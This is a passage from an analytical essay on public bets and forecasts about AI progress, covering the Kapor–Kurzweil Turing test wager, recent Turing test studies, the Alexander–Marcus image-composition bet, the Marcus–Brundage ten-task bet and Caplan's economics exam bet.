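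Hype moves much faster. In mid-2025, Brooks saw no ads for AI agents on San Francisco's buses. A year later, it was hard to find a bus with AI ads for anything else.

Deployment is also slow, even for software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Brooks says it "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up", because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Reshaping an economy takes longest, over fifty years of wide use in the cases he lists, which include domestic electricity and shipping containers. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds an example from his own career, a contribution he made to robotics forty years ago that took thirty years to start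 becoming practical.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects useful language models to be "surrounded by lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and he has praised coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field. His rule of thumb for robots is that reaching 99.9% reliability takes at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration, and each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten more.

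Software may improve faster than machines with motors and grippers. ChatGPT's failures on staying accurate fell from 47.8% to 24.9% between the April 2025 and June 2026 versions, about fourteen months. If that pace continued, a tenfold drop would take

$$14 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(47.8/24.9)} \approx 49 \text{ months},$$

or about four years. The same calculation for following preferences gives six. Two scores are a thin basis for a trend, and the first failures that engineers fix tend to be the easy ones, so the later nines could take much longer.

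The conversational agent fits poorly with Brooks's claim about deployment. By his own account, it still lacked a proper memory in January 2026, and that had yet to be invented, so research was the slow part. The part he had expected to go quickly did, for the reason he gave in 2018.

The best evidence against him is how fast people took up chat assistants. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of 2022, and by September 2026, less than four years later, OpenAI was reporting over a billion weekly users. A reader of the August essay suggested that generative AI might be shortening the old cycles to perhaps ten years. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it about every example he had used. His reply doesn't account for ChatGPT, the most relevant piece of software, which was widely adopted in about a fifth of the twenty years that may be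 typical.

Brooks's argument survives only as a narrower claim about businesses. A person can try ChatGPT in a minute for free and ignore a bad answer, but a bank that automates its phone line has to connect the system to customers' accounts, retrain staff and take responsibility for mistakes. Brooks's reasons for expecting delay are mostly about such organisations. Drive-through ordering is therefore a fairer test of those reasons than ChatGPT's user count, because restaurants have to make a voice agent work in each lane.

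## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test, 2002 to 2029

In 2002, sixteen years before Brooks made his prediction, Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet on whether a computer would converse well enough to pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, predicted that none would. Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, bet that one would. They agreed on several pages of rules for deciding who had won, whereas Brooks never defined three words that the verdict on his prediction depended on.

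The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. In its usual form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

The $20,000 staked in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet through its Long Bets project. Wired reported in 2002 that all stakes in the project count as charitable donations from the day of the bet. Neither man can get his money back, so the stakes are a poor guide to how confident each was.

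### How a computer would win

Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", people the judges don't know, who compete with the computer to seem human.

Each of the three judges interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Judges can ask about anything, and candidates can lie about their lives. The judges and human foils can't use AI, because the rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether inside or outside the body.

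The computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two foils.

Even a perfect imitator could easily fail. Suppose the judges can't tell the candidates apart, so they rank them at random and each calls only the lowest-ranked one a machine. The computer then has a 3/4 chance of fooling any one judge, and its chance of fooling at least two is

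$$3\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 0.84.$$

The ranking test is harder to pass. Without ties, the computer would come in the top two of four half the time. Ties count in its favour, which raises the chance to 9/16, or 56%. With judges like these, any computer that passes on ranking has also fooled two of them, so its chance of passing the whole trial is also 56%.

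A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, the perfect imitator's chance is 92% if one pass is enough, 59% if it needs two and 18% if it needs all three. The committee, on which each bettor controls one seat, will have to settle this.

Any committee member can call a session before 2029 by paying for it, and the last session takes place in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

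### What each man argued

Kapor's essay, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), starts from the range of subjects a judge can ask about, such as art, science, personal history and relationships, and the connections between them. He thought a machine might win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on recalling facts, but he doubted that one could match human imagination. He argued that people have bodies and feelings and learn mostly from experience, and that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has put it into words. He expected that a computer that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and that a smart judge would notice.

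Kurzweil based his argument on exponential growth in computing. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations a second and expected ordinary silicon chips to match that before 2020. For the software, he expected scientists to work out how each region of the brain operates, eventually by sending scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries. He thought a machine built on the same principles could then educate itself by reading.

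In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed with what he called Kapor's most compelling point, that most experience isn't book learning, but he thought machines would get experience from dealing with people. He also noted that a machine has to defend an invented life story, which is harder than describing a real one, so it would need more than human intelligence to pass the test.

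Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's hardware figure by 2013, but he was wrong about the software. Engineers built systems that converse well by training them on enormous amounts of text, without first working out how the brain does it. This is close to the library method that Kapor expected to fail. Experiments can test how much tacit knowledge a machine can pick up from text.

### Tests of five and fifteen minutes

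The Daily Dot reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute chats at a 2014 University of Reading competition, where the pass mark was 30%. That mark comes from a prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular people, explains that it was never his criterion for passing. Kurzweil had the most to gain from accepting that the result settled the bet, but he was unimpressed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

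Language models produced much stronger results. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Jones and Bergen released their first results in March 2025. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen, and then chose which was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so 50% means interrogators did no better than guessing.

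Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, giving each model one of two sets of instructions. The basic version explained the game and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The "persona" version also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

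| Machine | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, the persona raised the rate at which interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person from 36% to 73%. The basic instructions already told it to pass as human, so it seems to have had the ability but needed more guidance on how to do it.

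The results count against Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to expose a machine, probably because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a jailbreak (a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions), but few did either.

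Extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama's win rate among Prolific participants was nine percentage points lower in the fifteen-minute games, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 isn't much help because both the model and the time limit changed.

In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans*, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. Conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included captioning pictures and estimating colours, so the study is better evidence of the range of tasks on which machines can imitate people than of whether a machine can keep up an invented life for two hours.

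### What the bet's judges could do differently

The bet gives judges eight times as long with each candidate as the fifteen-minute games did. Jones and Bergen's participants exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation in those games. At the same pace, a judge in the bet would exchange about 176 with each candidate, and could concentrate on one candidate at a time instead of two. The judge would have plenty of time to return to a story about a first job and check whether the details had changed.

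The committee can also pick better judges, such as people who study language models and know which jailbreaks work. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were students and online workers who never learned whether their guesses were right, and many just made small talk. Expertise might matter less than expected, since interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. But no one in the study had two hours, a reputation at stake and practice at catching machines. Jones and Bergen recommend trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

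A win rate above 50% also doesn't necessarily mean a machine would pass the bet's test. The study's interrogators compared one machine with one person, while the bet's judges have to rank a machine among three people. Those people may also try harder to seem human than students participating for course credit.

### Why forecasters gave 85% and traders 54%

Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor*. In late October 2025, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Manifold's *AGI When?* quotes an earlier Metaculus figure of about 88%, so the forecast had changed little.

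On Manifold, people trade on predictions with play money, and a market's price serves as its forecast. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing* listed two markets on the bet at 52% and 55%. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets, gives the latest figure for the site's main market on the bet as 54%, from June 2026.

Traders have given two main reasons for doubting Kurzweil's chances. One is that companies train their assistants to be honest, and an assistant that admits to being an AI loses at once. A trader on *AGI When?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose. This claim is too strong, because a page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a shy young person, and anyone with the skill and money can retrain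 a model whose weights are public. Whoever calls a session also chooses the computer, so Kurzweil doesn't have to enter an off-the-shelf assistant. Somebody would still have to build a system that deceives well enough to pass, though, and a company would gain little from doing so.

The other reason is that someone has to hold the test. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a smaller market that stood at 60% in July 2025, resolves only on an announcement from the Long Now Foundation, so excellent results in another laboratory wouldn't count. One trader doubted that anyone had planned a test, and another replied that Long Bets seemed committed to holding one in 2029.

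The Loebner Prize, for many years the best-known Turing test competition, last ran in 2019. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous". Under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, Kapor wins if the test never takes place, unless he concedes.

These doubts could account for the whole gap. Suppose a trader agrees that a purpose-built machine would have an 85% chance of passing, but sees only a 64% chance that someone builds one and the foundation tests it properly. Multiplying the two gives 54%. Metaculus forecasters should have allowed for the same problems, since their question is also about the bet itself, but some may have forecast only whether AI will be good enough.

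Play money can't be the full explanation, because Metaculus forecasters don't stake money either, and a related Metaculus forecast is closer to Manifold's. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, three months later than in February. The 75% point was October 2033, so the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 was between 50% and 75%, probably nearer 50%. That question had only 175 forecasters and doesn't depend on the same organisers as the bet, but its forecast is hard to reconcile with 85% for the bet.

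### Passing as human and processing a refund

To win the bet, Kurzweil needs a machine that can imitate a person on any subject. An online shop needs one that refunds the right order, and a system could do either job without being able to do the other. The machine that wins the bet might still refund the wrong order, and the judges would never discover this weakness because they have no orders or refund policy to check its work against. Another system might process every refund correctly but lose the bet by saying that it is an AI.

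Jones and Bergen's results show that a program can pass as human without being able to serve customers. ELIZA, which can't look up an order or understand a returns policy, passed about as often as GPT-4o did with basic instructions. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Mistakes can also help a program pass, although they wouldn't help it serve customers. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing*, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would. One interrogator picked a witness as the human because of an error.

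The bet also requires much less consistency than customer service does. A machine can pass a trial by fooling two of three judges, but a shop would soon switch off an agent that got only two of every three refunds right. Customer service tests measure this reliability directly.

In other ways the bet's test is much harder than handling refunds, because a refund agent can decline to discuss poetry. Both men recognised the difference in 2002. Kurzweil wrote that computers were already passing "narrow" Turing tests, such as playing chess like a grandmaster, and that the full test was far more difficult. Kapor accepted that the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules supplied by specialists, could cope with facts in "narrow, rigid domains". He doubted Kurzweil mainly because human experience is broad and hard to fake, and a refund agent doesn't need that breadth of experience or have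 to fake it.

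## Scott Alexander, Gary Marcus and the bets on whether larger models stop making mistakes

A refund agent has to stop making mistakes, though it doesn't have to pass as human. One reason to expect this soon is that each new language model gets right much of what the previous one got wrong. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in June 2022 and bet a reader $100 on it. He was mainly answering Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who collects language models' mistakes and doubts that making the models bigger will fix them. Marcus has since offered bets with larger stakes and much harder tasks.

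### Fifteen prompts that used to fail

In January 2020, Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had completed incorrectly. Each prompt was the beginning of a passage. One described two trophies on a table, added another, and asked for the total, which GPT-2 gave as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that the model's knowledge was superficial and that it was time to consider other approaches.

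OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 later that year, and Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found new failures in it. In one example, somebody pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."

For Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander ran a sample of these prompts through a newer version of GPT-3. It passed between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and scored 4.5 on six that the first GPT-3 had failed. It got the half mark for a story about a lawyer who wears a swimsuit to court because his suit is stained, as it at least recognised that this isn't normal court attire. For each GPT-2 prompt, Alexander also tried a similar example in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's exact wording, and found no sign of that.

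Alexander inferred that the errors critics point out tend to disappear within a year or two, when the next model comes out. The critics then find slightly harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. He didn't think this proved Marcus wrong about whether such models could ever match human intelligence, but he thought lists of failures were poor evidence either way because they kept going out of date.

Alexander's scores support a weaker claim, since the newer model still failed between 3.5 and 5.5 of the 15 prompts. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus also relayed a more serious objection from Davis, that Alexander had tested only prompts the old model got wrong and so couldn't detect any on which the new one had got worse.

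Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly 60% of the time. About 40 will fail on the first run. If a reviewer reruns only those 40, about 24 will pass, and he will report that 60% of the errors are gone even though the model is the same. He will also miss the 24 or so failures he would have seen if he had rerun the other 60 prompts.

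Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions on the newer version. He found fewer wild answers and some corrections, but some answers had become worse, and the overall gain was modest. Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. Later results have favored Alexander on the original examples, at least. In a later exchange with Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter revisited a batch of the GPT-2 failures and wrote that AI now handles them all "perfectly well".

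### A raven with a key in its mouth

The $100 bet was about AI-generated images. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts the way a description specifies. When Alexander asked it for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it sometimes put the lipstick on the astronaut. He guessed that "a few months of future research" would fix most such problems.

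A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. He believed the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world. He argued that language models had the same weakness and produced good results only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation, as with poetry. He suspected that a true solution would be as hard as building human-level AI. His objection would apply to customer service too, because a caller who wants to cancel her second order and change the address on her first leaves no room for interpretation. The agent has to attach each instruction to the right order, much as the image generator has to put the lipstick on the fox.

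They agreed to test the best image model available on 1 June 2025. The model would make ten images for each of five prompts, including a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

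After three months, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted one robot as a farmer because it had a little hat. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, then had ten of its workers grade the images. They split evenly on the best llama image because some thought the bell looked like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI decided that only one prompt, a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, had clearly passed. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

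Forecasters also expected success too soon. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. When Chen's team checked in January 2024, the best model passed two prompts. The next serious candidate was Google's Imagen 3, which got four out of five in the LessWrong forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander was stricter this time and gave it three.

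| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Chen's team) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Chen's team) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (LessWrong post) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o settled the bet by getting all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the farmer's basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

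Alexander won the bet because its three-year deadline allowed for slower progress than he had first predicted. He initially suggested that the errors would last a few months, and then that a bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 would solve "all of these problems" in a year or two. DALL-E 3 solved two of the five. Leaving aside the claim he withdrew, no model reached a winning score until about two and a half years after the bet.

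### Ten tries for each picture

The terms were also lenient. Counting a prompt as passed if any of ten images is right is pass@k with k = 10. Suppose each image has the same chance p of being right. Alexander would have had an even chance of winning when each prompt had an even chance of passing:

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067.$$

So a model that got 14 out of 15 images wrong would have won half the time. Vitor noticed the problem soon after making the bet. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, Marcus on AI, he wrote that taking only the best sample made the AI's job too easy, but that he wouldn't withdraw from the bet because of it.

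GPT-4o succeeded on all five prompts, which was far better than the terms required. But five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence, and the prompts had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but objected to the further claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that a developer can train a model on any known prompt, or on thousands of variations of it, without solving the general problem.

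Marcus then tried a new prompt on GPT-4o, asking for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In under an hour, he had half a dozen clear failures. Alexander had also reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

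A model can therefore handle every known failure correctly and still fail often on requests that nobody has tried. Say an airline's agent fails on 5% of requests, and the staff have written down 200 of the failures. If the next model passes all 200, its overall failure rate may have fallen to 1%. Or the developer may have trained it on those 200, in which case the rate on everything else is still about 5%. The airline can't tell which from the list, so it would have to test the model on a fresh sample of requests from real calls.

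Marcus's method has the opposite weakness. He searches for prompts that break the model, so his findings show that failures exist, which Alexander never denied. They don't show how often ordinary requests fail, because prompts like the one about a three-headed bear are rare in settings such as calls to an airline. Neither man measured the failure rate on a random sample of real user requests, which is the number a business needs.

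Image models have kept improving since. In April 2026, Willison shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican on a bicycle while a police car chases them. Marcus had called his 2022 essay on failures with this kind of image *Horse Rides Astronaut*. The model also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which nobody had requested. The addition is funny in a picture, but an agent that added an unrequested seat upgrade would be making an expensive mistake.

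### What Alexander did and didn't predict

The argument that the next model will remove the errors is stronger in a narrow domain than for AI in general. Customers keep asking for the same things, so a recorded error will probably come up again, and fixing it helps many callers. Unusual calls are harder. Suppose 95% of an airline's calls are about a hundred common requests, and each of the remaining calls is different. If engineers fix every error on the common requests, the agent could still fail on up to 5% of calls. To fail on fewer than 1%, it must handle more than four in five of the unusual calls correctly, or recognise that it can't and pass them to a person.

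Alexander never predicted that errors would vanish. In 2022, Marcus offered to bet him that Marcus and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4, then unreleased, within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. He explained that his claim had mainly been that the next update would fix particular minor problems.

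Alexander and Marcus disagreed about where the improvements would stop. Marcus thinks language models make absurd mistakes because they lack a model of how the world works, and that more text won't supply one. He favours combining them with symbolic systems, programs that manipulate facts according to explicit rules. Alexander replied that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and, by an estimate he called irresponsible, the human brain has 100 trillion. He argued that bad reasoning by a system a thousandth of the brain's size is weak evidence of how a full-sized one would reason.

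Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. The child had every part of the brain that adults have, so Alexander doubted that such mistakes prove a missing faculty. One child and a handful of questions can't establish much. He admitted he was close to 50–50 on whether bigger models of the same kind would be enough.

Alexander, the best-known defender of short estimates in this dispute, also gave cautious probabilities in 2022. He gave a 97% chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that even Marcus would call significantly better. But he gave only a 66% chance of one that made "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning, perhaps good enough to beat a ten-year-old.

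### An offer to Elon Musk

Marcus had already tried to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wouldn't arrive by 2029. AGI usually means AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence. Musk had written on Twitter at the end of May 2022 that it would most likely arrive by then.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, give the terms. AI would have to do at least three of five things:

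- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and others soon raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk didn't reply.

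These tasks are closer to customer service than the picture bet was because the system must do them "reliably", and one success in ten tries would clearly not be enough. But Marcus didn't specify a success rate. If a system answers 95 of 100 questions about a novel correctly, one judge might call it reliable and another might not, because of the five wrong answers.

Musk has kept making predictions. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he guessed that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) writes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no response. Wadhwa and Marcus had argued that Musk should either bet or admit that his predictions were hunches. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for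 him. Since he had little to gain by winning, his silence is weak evidence of what he believes.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, took Marcus's bet. The two announced their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI can do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice.

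At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The real figure is less clear, because both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins. Brundage gives away $20,000 either way, and if he loses the bet, he only loses the choice of charity. Marcus asked readers in a note not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Outsiders were much less confident than Brundage. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

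A panel that both men accept will judge the result and will have wide discretion. As in the phone banking survey, the test is whether a task is feasible. The judges can allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

The panel hasn't had to rule yet, and the clearest ruling from either party is Marcus's. On 2 September 2026, he wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He has an interest in the answer, and some of the most relevant results came in the following three months. A less strict reading in early December 2026 would look like this:

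| Task | Could AI do it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Arguable |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Probably |
| Write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without inventing facts | Arguable |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Arguable |
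| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | No |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn written proofs into computer-checkable form | Probably |

**Novels and films.** In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025, and models have improved since. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar milestone a 99% chance of being reached before 2030. The film task is harder to judge because the system has to know when to laugh. A panel can ask it to explain a joke, but would have to decide whether an explanation is enough.

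An obituary or a legal brief fails if the system makes things up. For briefs, a developer could add an ordinary program that looks up every cited case in a legal database and rejects any that doesn't exist. The bet's terms seem to allow this kind of tailoring, and a bank could check account numbers in the same way. Invented details are harder to catch in an obituary because no single database holds the facts of a person's life.

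**Video games.** *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions, reports that its author had thought AI was about 80% likely to play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The bet requires much more, because AI must pick up almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.

The result of the coding task depends on how literally the judges take "bug-free". Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, and testing can't prove that none remain. Brundage has a good case if the judges accept software that works through a long trial. But if one obscure bug is enough to fail, almost no human or machine could pass.

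The commenter who exchanged views with Marcus on Astral Codex Ten wrote that everyone agreed AI hadn't yet produced Pulitzer-level books, Oscar-level screenplays or Nobel-level discoveries. That still seems right for books and screenplays, but there is now a much stronger case that AI has reached that level in discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 mathematics problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for them, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them.

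VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few results in any science are more famous. However, the bet requires "little or no human involvement", which is an obstacle for Brundage because VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

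Converting proofs into a form a computer can check is the only task with a numerical threshold. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, which covered arbitrary proofs, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to papers that rely on mathematics already in computer-checked libraries, or that readers can trace back to it with limited extra reading. The AI must convert 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of passing, and one that succeeds on 99% would have an 82% chance.

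The Riemann proof shows that AI can help produce the hardest formal proofs, though formalizing other people's papers is a separate skill. Litt had bet against AI's mathematical ability, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he has conceded.

If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. Suppose each has a 95% chance by the end of 2027. If the tasks were independent, his chance of winning would be 0.95^8, or 66%, and he would need nearly 99% on each to reach 91%. They aren't independent, because one better model would help with several of them, so his chance would be higher than 66%. But a single strict ruling on "bug-free" or "almost any" would still lose him the bet.

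### "No more than four" in 2025

Just after making the bet, Marcus predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, the bet's first year. He listed this among his "high confidence" predictions and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none of the tasks were reliably solved.

A year later, Marcus graded himself correct, writing that no system had solved more than four "or maybe any". Taylor agreed. The forecast was also fairly safe, since any result from zero to four would have made it true. By Marcus's own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 held up. In many of them, he predicted that an advance wouldn't arrive, or that a problem would continue, for another twelve months. Slow progress can't make such forecasts wrong, and the same is true of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates.

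One of the 17 was about agents, the kind of system a company would use for refunds or rebooking. Marcus predicted that they would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". At the end of the year he wrote that they had not been reliable, but he didn't revisit the exception. Although he is skeptical of language models in most other respects, he had left open the possibility that one could already be reliable in a narrow enough job, and none of his ten tasks tests that.

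## Bets settled by exams, benchmarks and a mathematics contest

A panel must decide what counts as "reliably" or "Pulitzer-level" for most of the tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. Three other bets, made between 2021 and 2023, depended mainly on test scores. In all three, the person who expected slower progress did worse.

### A D in January, an A in March

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had made more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades and had yet to lose one, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). His friend and fellow economist Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their students, so in January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, expecting a C−. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, as Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

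Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, thought AI would soon do much better. He bet Caplan $500 at even odds that, by 30 January 2029, an AI would earn an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms (Caplan, 2023, *AI Bet!*). Barnett chooses the AI, which gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as if it were a student. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. If he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one.

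Caplan argued from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. A reader replied that anyone who always says no on these grounds will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world.

OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and another reader, Collin Gray, had it take the same midterm. It scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had a 50% chance of an A, and the results were independent, Barnett's chance of winning would have been

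$$6\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{7}{64} \approx 11\%.$$

Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. His estimate is about right if the AI earns an A on nine exams out of ten, since it would then fall short of five As 11% of the time. Traders gave him a 7% chance in early 2025, according to the related markets listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

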